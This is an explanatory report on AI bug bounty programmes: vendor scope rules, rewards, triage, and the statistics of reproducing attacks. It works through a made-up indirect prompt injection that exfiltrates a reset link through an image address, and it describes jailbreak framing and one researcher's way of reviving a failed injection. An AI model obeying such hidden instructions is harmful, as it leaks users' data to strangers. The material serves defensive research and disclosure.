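# Bug bounty programmes for AI systems: how they work and what returning researchers have found

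## What is a bug bounty programme, and what changes when the product is an AI system?

A bug bounty programme is a firm's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products, provided the reports meet published rules. Software companies have run these programmes for decades. Since 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have extended such offers to chatbots and the underlying models, and more recently to AI agents, models that act through tools such as a browser, an e-mail account or a code shell. Practices developed for ordinary software only partly fit these products, because language models can fail in ways that conventional programs mostly do not.

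### Terms and parties

A security flaw is usually called a vulnerability. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability in its reference page *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For example, a rule that strangers may not read a customer's mail counts even if nobody has written it down. The cause can be a defect in the code, a configuration, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared form for reporting AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prefer the broader term "flaw", which covers violations of safety policy and other undesirable effects as well as security problems. A chatbot that tells a user how to make a poison has a flaw in this sense, although nobody has broken into anything. Much of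 the disagreement over what AI bounties should pay for comes from the difference between these two definitions.

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published set of rules that tells outsiders where to report flaws, which systems they may test and by what methods. It does not promise payment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required federal civilian agencies to publish one in its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020). The directive gave three reasons why people who find a flaw keep quiet or go straight to the public: they cannot find out where to report it, they doubt that anyone is working on a repair, or they fear a lawsuit. Firms can address the fear of a lawsuit by offering safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research within their rules. The newest official guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability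 Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), recommends safe harbour wording to software suppliers generally. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

A bounty adds payment for reports. In its 2020 directive, CISA observed that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but may also bring in more low-quality reports. Firms therefore need a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw for which a programme accepts reports, and triage, which is the checking, grading and routing of those reports. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this stage "validation and prioritization" and places it between the report and the repair.

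During triage, the firm also has to catch duplicates, which are reports of flaws it already knows about, usually because someone else reported them first. The second finder typically gets nothing, though they may have done just as much work. Google (2023) ruled out rewards for known issues in its criteria for AI bugs, and OpenAI promises credit only to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change.

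A bug bounty programme involves three parties. The firm owns the product, writes the rules and decides what to repair. A hosting platform, most often HackerOne or Bugcrowd, publishes the rules, receives reports and helps with triage and payment. The independent researcher works without a contract and is paid only if a report qualifies. A penetration tester, by contrast, is hired by the firm to attack an agreed target for a set time. Some programmes are open to anyone, and others only to invited researchers. A researcher can also publish a finding outside any programme, without a bounty, as an independent disclosure.

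### From browsers to chatbots

Early bounties were sporadic and sometimes playful. In 1983 Hunter & Ready advertised a Volkswagen Beetle as the reward for finding a bug in its VRTX operating system. In 1995 Netscape offered a bounty for bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how vendors and outside researchers started out as antagonists and later reached a settlement that included bounties. Researchers could work openly and get paid, and firms got time to fix a flaw before it became public. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded around 2012, turned this arrangement into a service that firms could buy.

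In the summer of 2021, Twitter tried the idea on its saliency algorithm, a machine-learning model that predicted where people would look first in a picture and cropped the picture around that spot. Twitter (2021) shared the model and the cropping code, took entries through HackerOne from 30 July to 6 August, and had a panel of judges score them. Tech Brew (2021) reported $7,000 in prize money. Twitter called this a bounty, but it was a contest in form, with a closing date and prizes for the best entries, whereas a bounty programme stays open and pays for any report that qualifies. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security programme and warned that it would close any bias report submitted there.

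In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter reported that the winner altered faces step by step and showed that the model tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned versions. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

Avin and colleagues, writing in December 2021, pointed to Twitter's experiment and proposed bounties for bias and safety flaws in released AI systems generally. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, worked at OpenAI. But when OpenAI launched its own programme on 11 April 2023, it asked for vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, as conventional programmes do (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd hosted the programme, and rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty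 program’*, reported hundreds of sign-ups and 14 flaws within 24 hours. By March 2026, the programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, or between 11 and 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That total covers all of OpenAI's products, so it gives little indication of how many flaws involved a model.

Microsoft and Google followed in October 2023. On the 12th, Microsoft (2023) offered up to $15,000 for flaws in its AI-powered Bing products, including those in the Edge browser and the Skype mobile app. On the 26th, Google published criteria for AI flaws within its existing reward programme, which had paid more than $12 million across all products in 2022.

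In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a different kind of flaw, namely ways of getting past a safety system it had not yet deployed. The offer was open to researchers it invited through HackerOne. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company had already been running an invite-only programme that rewarded safety findings in its public models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying people who find safety flaws in chatbot outputs. OpenAI opened a public programme for safety flaws, separate from its security programme, on 25 March 2026.

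### One e-mail with hidden instructions

One made-up case can illustrate most of the vocabulary of AI flaws. Anna has an assistant with access to her mailbox, and every morning she asks it to summarise her new mail. An attacker sends her an email that looks like a delivery notice. Below the visible text, the attacker has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, instructing the assistant to find the latest message with a password-reset link and to include in the summary an image whose web address ends in that link.

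Anna sees a delivery notice. The model receives her request and the e-mail's full text, including the white letters, as one stream of words. Nothing in that stream reliably separates what Anna wants from what a stranger wrote. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, the assistant searches the mailbox and writes the image address into the summary. Anna's mail program then tries to load the image from the attacker's server. That request includes the reset link, which the attacker reads in the server's log.

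The hidden paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because it sits in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the model's own input box, as when a visitor to a shop's website tells the support chatbot to disregard the shop's instructions and reveal them. Moving the reset link to a place where the attacker can read it is data exfiltration. The assistant is an agent because it can search the mailbox as well as talk about it, and that ability makes the injection useful to the attacker. The attack path is the chain of steps from the e-mail to the server log.

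In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce something its safeguards should refuse, perhaps by presenting a request for a nerve agent recipe as a scene from a novel. Any victim is a third person harmed later, not the user. A jailbreak is universal when one method works across a whole set of forbidden questions. For its 2024 bounty, Anthropic fixed the set in advance and required answers to a defined number of the questions.

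A direct injection and a jailbreak can have identical wording, so it is more useful to distinguish them by whose account or data is harmed. Google adopted this distinction in 2023, accepting injections that change a victim's account without the victim seeing them and rejecting jailbreaks in the researcher's own session.

### The same input may succeed only sometimes

A conventional program nearly always does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, though there are exceptions, such as flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations. A language model composes its answer piece by piece, and the software around it usually picks each piece at random from the likelier candidates. The assistant may therefore ignore the white paragraph on one attempt and follow it on the next. So the researcher reports a success rate, and the firm has to decide what rate is worth its attention.

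OpenAI's safety programme (2026) requires an injection that hijacks a victim's agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI published no measurement to support this figure, which seems intended to keep triage manageable. It cannot separate harmless attacks from dangerous ones, because attacks with much lower success rates can still do harm when repeated. If an attack works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 10% success rate, twenty e-mails to the same person have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5%, an attacker who sends one e-mail to each of a thousand people can expect about fifty victims.

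Chance also affects verification. An attack that works exactly 50% of the time will succeed fewer than five times in ten trials about 38% of the time, so if the threshold is 50%, an accurate report can easily fail a short test. Fixes are even harder to confirm. If an attack fails all ten times after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes roughly 300 failures in a row. These figures also assume that the attacker keeps sending the same text, whereas a real attacker would change it.

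### A learned weakness has no faulty line

When a website lets a visitor smuggle database commands into a search box, a programmer can usually find the line of code that pasted the visitor's text into the command, and rewrite it. When a model follows instructions hidden in white text in an e-mail, there is no such line to rewrite, because the behaviour comes from training and is spread over an enormous number of numerical weights. Twitter had this problem with its much simpler cropping model, whose biases seemed to be embedded in the model itself and often learned from its training data, which recorded where people looked. Twitter responded by using the model less. It had begun showing standard photographs uncropped in May 2021, before the contest.

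OpenAI has excluded such flaws from its security bounty altogether for this reason. Its rules as of November 2025 ruled out jailbreaks because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That description seems right, but it is less clear that it justifies the exclusion, since Anthropic has offered money for jailbreaks and OpenAI itself runs private campaigns for them, for instance on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A firm that pays for a jailbreak learns where a safeguard fails. Even if there is nothing to patch in the ordinary sense, it can use that knowledge in further training or in a separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs.

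Parts of the attack on Anna also depend on ordinary code. Her mail program loads images from any address, and the assistant is allowed to search her whole mailbox even when she asks only for a summary of new messages. An engineer can block both, which permanently stops the reported attack. But the model will still follow hidden instructions, so an attacker may still get the data out by having it write a clickable link instead of an image. Security specialists would call the repair an incomplete fix, because it stops the reported attack without removing the underlying weakness, and the link attack a variant, because it exploits the same weakness in a different way.

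### Behaviour can change while the code stays the same

Suppose further training has made the model ignore the white paragraph, and three months later the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The hidden paragraph may start to work again, even though nobody has changed the mail program or the assistant's code, because the new model came out of a different training run. The return of a flaw after it was fixed is called a regression. New tools can also make an existing flaw more serious. An injection that could only spoil a summary can do more harm once the assistant is able to send mail.

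Ordinary software has a similar problem because programs depend on libraries that other people update. A programmer can generally pin a library to a numbered version and read what changed, but the user of a hosted chatbot often cannot do either.

The support for this in the literature is indirect. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers told them that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, exists in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other firms' products. Yet most of the systems surveyed asked only for the model's name or left such details to a free-text field. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the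 form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. This is good evidence that developers see the same flaw behave differently across versions and channels, but it doesn't measure how often an update has undone a repair.

When a new model is released, researchers have reason to retry attacks that failed on the old one, and doing so takes almost no effort.

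## Which flaws in AI products do the programmes pay for?

Most programmes pay when an attacker can use an AI product to reach someone else's data or account, and most refuse to pay when a user only gets a model to produce text it should have withheld. Firms disagree about many of the flaws between these two cases, and many firms that sell AI products have published no rules.

### What 264 vendors accept

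*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 firms that build products with substantial AI capabilities. The firms come from lists of products in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research company. The sample therefore covers the well-known model developers, AI applications and data-science platforms, but not firms that merely put a chatbot on their website.

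For each firm, the team searched security.txt files (standard files in which websites name their security contacts), the large bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the firm's own site. They found 168 documents, sorted the contents under 15 headings such as scope, safe harbour and rewards, and searched for AI terms taken from published glossaries. Forty-eight firms had written about AI flaws. The team divided those passages into 422 units and coded each by theme. Two authors separately coded the same 100 units and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The first author coded the rest.

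The team found no disclosure channel of any kind at 96 firms, or 36%, and at 68% of data-science platforms. Another 40% of firms ran a bounty, 16% took reports under a published policy without paying, and 21 firms gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, compared with 48% of model developers. Firms that mentioned AI also wrote fuller policies in general. For example, 67% of them offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. That gap may have more to do with the size and experience of the firms than with AI.

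A firm whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy, yet it patched a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run arbitrary code. A researcher could not have known in advance that Cursor would accept the report.

In the policies of the 48 firms, Piao and colleagues counted 140 cases in which a vendor accepted or excluded a particular kind of flaw. The main ones were these:

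| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions the attacker has no permission for | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
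| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the vendors that took a position on that flaw, so the 27% for jailbreaks means three vendors out of eleven. The paper gives conflicting figures for hallucination (17% and 14%) and harmful output (45% and 42%). The 14% and 45% used here follow from the paper's counts.

Vendors accepted 91% of the flaws that they defined by the security goal an attacker defeats, such as keeping one customer's data away from another. Acceptance was generally lower for flaws they defined by technique or by what the model produced. But a researcher could describe the same attack in more than one way. The attack on Anna's mailbox, for example, could be called a prompt injection or unauthorised access to data. Some of the differences in the table are therefore due to wording, and a report that opens with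 the stolen reset link probably has a better chance of being accepted than one that opens with the white text.

### Three profiles, and how the policies changed

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 firms into three profiles. They called 46 of them proactive because they told researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and published criteria, examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The remaining eight, which at the time included OpenAI, took reports of AI issues through a form or address but did not pay for them.

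The 115 silent firms had a way to report flaws but did not mention AI. For 49 of them, the hosting platform's submission form included AI categories, so researchers could still file a report under an AI heading. The 103 restrictive firms were the 96 without any reporting channel and seven that refused AI reports outright. "Restrictive" seems a poor word for the 96, since a young company without a security address has probably not considered whether to accept AI reports. The 46 proactive firms and the seven that refused also add up to 53, but the paper counts only 48 firms that mentioned AI.

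Only 33 programmes published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than it did for the most serious conventional flaws.

The team compared archived copies of the policies and the platforms' change logs, and found 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems. The next was by Asana, which makes work-planning software and announced that it would consider prompt injections. The paper gives the date of this change as June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates look doubtful because "prompt injection" only became a common term in 2022, and the date may belong to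 an older version of the same page.

Three vendors changed their programmes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. Vendors widened their programmes more often than they narrowed them. Additions to scope or to the accepted kinds of flaw made up 38% of all changes, and exclusions 19%. Microsoft made the most changes. For example, according to the revision history in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, it raised rewards in November 2024, began paying for flaws of moderate severity in February 2025, and dropped a category called "model manipulation" in September 2025.

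### The rules of five large developers

These policies go out of date quickly. The comparison below uses OpenAI's security rules as of November 2025, its safety announcement of March 2026, and the rules on Microsoft's and Meta's sites in spring 2026. Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the qualifying flaws include "rogue actions" by an AI system, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing and model theft.

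Anthropic long had an unpaid disclosure policy for its systems, which excluded adversarial testing of models and the content of their answers. On 7 May 2026 it closed that policy and directed all reports to its bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). It separately offers rewards for universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 according to an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

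| Programme | Accepted | Excluded | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products; model behaviour only with a verifiable security impact | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code run inside the intended sandbox | $20,000 | Anyone |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking, data exfiltration, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, content bypasses without demonstrable harm | None named at launch | Public programme, by application |
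| Google, AI | Rogue actions, data theft, phishing help, model theft | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Anyone |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws of moderate or higher severity, including injections that harm other users | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, content issues | $30,000 | Anyone eligible under its general terms |
| Anthropic | Security flaws in its systems; separately, universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that are not universal | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | Open for security flaws; by application or invitation for jailbreaks |
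| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as extraction of training data | Spam, social engineering, bugs without a security or privacy risk | $300,000 across all products; no separate figure for language models | Anyone; by invitation for one WhatsApp system |

A programme's top reward is a poor guide to what an AI flaw is likely to earn. Microsoft reserves its top reward of $30,000 for conventional flaws such as code injection. It pays at most $8,000 for flaws in the two categories most specific to models, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure", even when the flaw is critical and the report is excellent. Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the harm. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Meta's top reward of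 $300,000 is for taking over a phone through one of its apps or for breaking WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on protected servers.

Many of the flaws that programmes pay for in AI products have little to do with the model. TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched* reports that Meta paid $10,000 to Sandeep Hodkasia, who noticed that its chatbot gave each prompt and answer an identifying number. When he changed the number, Meta's servers sent him someone else's conversation. Any web application could have this fault. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, every vendor that took a position on data access accepted flaws of this kind.

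Vendors differ on whether to pay for leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a firm gives its model. Microsoft does not normally pay for them. Google accepted such leaks in its 2023 criteria if the prompt contained sensitive information. This seems the better rule, since a system prompt can be anything from a note on tone to a list of internal addresses.

Two less prominent clauses affect researchers who return to the same product. Meta may pay for a later report showing that a flaw remains or is worse than first judged. Microsoft normally doesn't pay for attack patterns if it is already working on broad mitigations for them. Read strictly, that clause could exclude new variants of prompt injection for as long as Microsoft is working on the general problem.

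Microsoft also limited its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Teams and Word, to participants in a live hacking event. The bounty ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Submissions from outside the event could still qualify for an award under Microsoft's standard policy, but the company did not promise one. Copilot is an obvious target for indirect injection because it handles office mail.

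Meta began taking reports on its generative AI features in 2023 and specified the scope for language models in 2024, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Meta's scope page still does not name prompt injection, and a researcher has to show that an injection amounts to a privacy or security issue.

These five firms are well ahead of some competitors. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers on safety, looked for bounties on model vulnerabilities at seven companies. It found none at DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic was the only one of the seven with a bounty for universal jailbreaks. For OpenAI the institute listed only early access for safety researchers, with no payment announced. OpenAI has since announced a paid jailbreak challenge, in August 2025, and a standing safety programme, in 2026.

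### OpenAI's change of position

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, it said that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" (quoted in The Verge Today). Fortune (2023) found that most of the first payouts were between $200 and $300, but a single $6,500 reward raised the average to $1,287.50.

Researchers who found a problem in the model's behaviour could report it through a feedback form, without payment. OpenAI extended safe harbour to that work and said it might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases". A problem in the model's answers could also qualify if it had a directly verifiable security impact on a product in scope. Under that exception, a prompt injection that stole another user's data could arguably have earned a reward even before 2026. But OpenAI listed the exclusions under a heading with an instruction to stop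 and read, and many researchers may have read no further.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of 25 March 2026 explicitly covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works reliably enough. It also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful agent actions if the report shows plausible and material harm. The programme accepts leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans or automation controls. The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme should not lose the claim.

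Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in private campaigns such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement is close to the 2023 objection that nobody can fix model problems one at a time, restated as a condition for payment. The main change is that OpenAI now pays for a weakness in agents that it cannot remove from the model with a single repair.

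So far there is little sign that OpenAI's new programme pays well. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewarded flaws and an average payout of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but said that few people may know of the programme or that OpenAI may be trying to spend little. Six rewards are too few to show which explanation is right. It is also unclear what period the six rewards cover, because the essay gives the programme's starting date as July 2025, eight months before OpenAI's public launch.

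### Do the reasons for excluding jailbreaks hold?

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its programme. They typically affect only the user's own session, they are hard to tell apart when deciding who reported one first, and there may be infinitely many of them. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them. The programme had received more than 140 submissions and paid over $50,000 in rewards since October 2023, and about one report in six led a product team to act.

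Other vendors gave overlapping reasons. Piao and colleagues counted eight that cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that regarded the reported behaviour as expected, five that cited poor reproducibility, four that considered the risk low, and two that said they could not patch the flaw.

The own-session argument holds for rude jokes and invented facts, since a user who gets a chatbot to swear has harmed nobody. It is much weaker for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because the victims would be people outside the session. The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes this point against OpenAI and Google, and calls for rewards wherever a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree about the most dangerous cases, since both have paid for jailbreaks in programmes with restricted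 entry.

Critics can also point to a mismatch between the flaws vendors pay for and the failures that become public. Piao and colleagues compared the vendors with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, while only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as reportable flaws. (The paper gives the number of incidents as 320 in one place and 319 in another.) The case this makes for a wider scope is weakened by the database's heavy reliance on news reports, which cover visible embarrassments more than quiet data theft. Many of the incidents also involve no attacker whom a bounty hunter could imitate. Piao and colleagues do not ask vendors to pay for reports of these problems, but recommend that firms at least track safety problems through dedicated reporting channels and share the data.

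Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all pay for reports of prompt injection when it harms another user, even though it comes from the same kind of learned behaviour as jailbreaks. The claim that nobody can fix a jailbreak as a discrete bug is therefore not enough reason to exclude jailbreaks, because the same reasoning would apply to prompt injection.

The phrase in the Piao paper's title, "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", has a similar problem. The paper presents it as a reason for leaving content safety out of scope, but in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* it comes from a general description of abuse risks, and the same rules accept such risks for reward. Google meant that a feature open to misuse usually needs protections against exploitation at scale, and that switching it off is often the wrong answer. It excluded jailbreaks separately, for the reasons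 above.

Deciding which submissions are duplicates is a more serious difficulty for an open programme. Suppose one researcher gets a forbidden answer by asking for a scene from a novel, and another by asking for a stage play. If the firm treats these as one flaw, the second researcher will feel cheated. If it treats them as two, people can keep submitting new claims just by changing the genre. A programme can limit this by defining the target more narrowly. In its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks for a general technique that gets past one named safeguard, a system of classifiers that screens for dangerous content.

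0DIN, a bounty programme that buys flaws in many companies' AI products, instead limits the topics it accepts. 0DIN's *Program Scope* distinguishes jailbreaks from attacks that make an application read, write or execute something without permission. 0DIN buys both, for $500 to $15,000. Although it specialises in jailbreaks, it turns many away because of their subject. The excluded subjects vary by model. For example, 0DIN does not buy bypasses about illicit substances for Claude for Chrome, or about copyright for IBM's Granite. 0DIN's position is also easier than Google's because it doesn't have to repair the models it lists. The duplicate problem seems a good reason to keep jailbreak bounties narrow, but not to abandon them. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and work out how to grade and deduplicate them.

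How easily a flaw's impact can be measured depends largely on the subject. OpenAI reasonably declines to pay for information that anyone can find with a search engine. It is much harder to judge whether an answer would help a competent poisoner, and doing so takes an expert. A fixed set of test questions makes that judgement manageable, but the programme then ignores everything outside the set.

### When the agent acts on other people's data

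Most of these reasons apply weakly, if at all, to the attack on Anna's mailbox. The attacker is a stranger targeting Anna's session, so the own-session argument does not apply. A researcher can easily show the impact by setting up two test accounts, sending the e-mail from one and producing the server log that contains the other's reset link. At least part of the flaw can also be fixed with a discrete change to the mail program's ordinary code.

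Duplicate reports are still a problem because an attacker can word the hidden paragraph in countless ways, but triage staff can group the reports by attack path, treating all e-mails that leak data through an image address as one flaw and leaks through a clickable link as another. Unreliable reproduction also remains a problem. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls OpenAI's 50% threshold far too high, and this criticism is somewhat justified for attacks that a stranger can repeat at will.

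When an AI agent can use tools, a jailbreak can also be an attack on someone else. If a user persuades their own agent to flood a stranger's website with false orders, the victim may never have used the product. OpenAI could accept a report of this under its clause on harmful agent actions, though its specific rule on forbidden actions at scale covers only its own website. Microsoft asks whether a prompt injection has a security impact on "users other than the attacker", which, read strictly, could exclude victims who do not use Copilot. Changing the wording to "anyone other than the attacker" would make it clear that they are included.

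Payments vary even for flaws that programmes accept as in scope. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that outsiders could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub and steal the keys and access tokens that the agents could use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum.

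## How does a report get from discovery to payment and repair?

Suppose a researcher called Ben discovers the attack on Anna's mailbox and reports it to the firm that makes her assistant. The firm's staff will try to repeat the attack, check whether they already know about it, grade its severity and pass it to the engineers responsible for the product. A repair and a payment may follow, in either order. At Google, a panel can decide on the reward while engineers are still working on the repair, so Ben may be paid well before the flaw is fixed.

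### Testing on the researcher's own accounts

Ben may not try the attack on Anna herself. OpenAI, for instance, allows security researchers to interact only with their own accounts unless it authorises otherwise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI's safety programme similarly requires any victim account to be a test account the researcher owns. Ben therefore opens two mailboxes, fills one with invented mail and a password-reset link for a dummy account, and uses the other to send it the e-mail with the white text. If a flaw exposes a stranger's data anyway, OpenAI expects him to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

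These rules protect users, but they limit what Ben can show. If his invented mailbox holds thirty messages and Anna's holds thirty thousand, an assistant that reliably finds the reset link in his may miss it in hers. The firm can repeat the attack on a larger internal mailbox and may well get a different success rate.

Ben then writes a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone else can repeat. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a report should describe the security impact and give clear steps for reproducing it. Ben should therefore include the e-mail, the exact request he typed as Anna, the assistant's settings, the model version, and the line in the server log where the reset link arrived. He should also say how many times he tried and how many attempts failed, because the model may sometimes ignore the hidden text.

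### How many successful attempts are enough?

OpenAI announced that an attack on an agent must work at least half the time but did not specify a number of attempts, so Ben has to decide how much testing would make his claim convincing.

Suppose he sends his e-mail ten times and it works nine times. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result by the usual statistical standard, runs from about 55% to almost 100%. This is all above 50%, so the result supports his claim. If the e-mail works only eight times, the interval starts at about 44%, and he can't rule out a true rate below 50%. An attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed at least eight times in ten in about 5.5% of such tests, but at least nine times in only about 1%.

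Ben would do better to make twenty attempts, because fifteen successes would be enough. If his attack works 80% of the time, he has only a 38% chance of at least nine successes in ten attempts, but an 80% chance of at least fifteen in twenty. Triage staff may not be this strict. If they look for only five successes in ten attempts, an attack that works just 30% of the time will pass about 15% of the time.

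Researchers also usually test more than one wording. If Ben tries twenty versions of the hidden paragraph ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will succeed nine or more times. He should pick the best version, test it again from scratch, and base his claim on the second test.

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same, but in practice the rate may change. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that worked the first time and then failed for a long time. Claude refused the hidden instructions, particularly when they contained an access key in plain text, and disguising the text did not reliably help. Rehberger got the attack working again by mixing in a lot of harmless code. If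 he had submitted his first version after its one success, triage staff probably could not have reproduced it.

An attack that works only 5% of the time falls far below OpenAI's threshold, yet it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The threshold makes more sense for an attack that an attacker can try only once, for example because the first failure would alert the victim. OpenAI could ask researchers how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

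### Triage and the search for duplicates

Ben's report arrives at a busy desk. Google receives around 200 reports a week, and gives each one a status that its author can follow:

| Status | What it means | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| New | The report is waiting for triage | Up to a few days |
| Assigned | A security engineer is checking whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do | Up to two weeks |
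| Accepted | The engineer has filed a bug with the product team, and a panel will vote on the reward | Two to three weeks for the vote |
| Fixed | A security engineer has verified the repair | No set time |
| Won't fix | The product works as intended, the impact is too small, or Google had already found the flaw itself | – |
| Duplicate | Ben or another outside researcher had already reported the flaw | – |

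If every stage takes as long as Google allows, Ben will wait nearly six weeks for a decision on his reward. During triage, his report also gets a priority, from P1 downwards. Google uses this only to sort the queue, so a P4 report may earn a substantial reward, and a P1 report may turn out to describe a feature that works as intended.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own records, found that most reports went no further than triage and did not lead to any bug for a product team to work on. In 2023 and 2024, Google's main programme and its cloud offshoot together received reports of 957 distinct vulnerabilities, or about nine a week. The figure of 200 reports a week comes from a different period and may cover different programmes, so the ratio between the two is only a rough guide.

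AI tools have made triage harder. Wang and colleagues describe an influx in 2025 of "slop", worthless reports written with these tools, which sometimes overwhelmed reviewers. The open-source project curl closed its bounty for this reason in January 2026, according to Clubic. The problem may be worse for AI products, because a model can convincingly appear to leak its secrets when it hasn't, so triage staff have to check whether the secrets are real.

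Next, the firm checks whether it already knows about the flaw. For conventional flaws, Google usually pays once per root cause. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, if one of a service's protections is accidentally switched off, Google pays only for the most serious case, not for every page that lacks the protection. It sometimes pays for a duplicate too, for instance if the second report makes the repair better or faster.

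Prompt injections are harder to group. If the root cause is the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, only the first report of an injection in a product would qualify for a bounty. Grouping by attack path seems better, since the firm can block each route by which data can leak with a separate repair.

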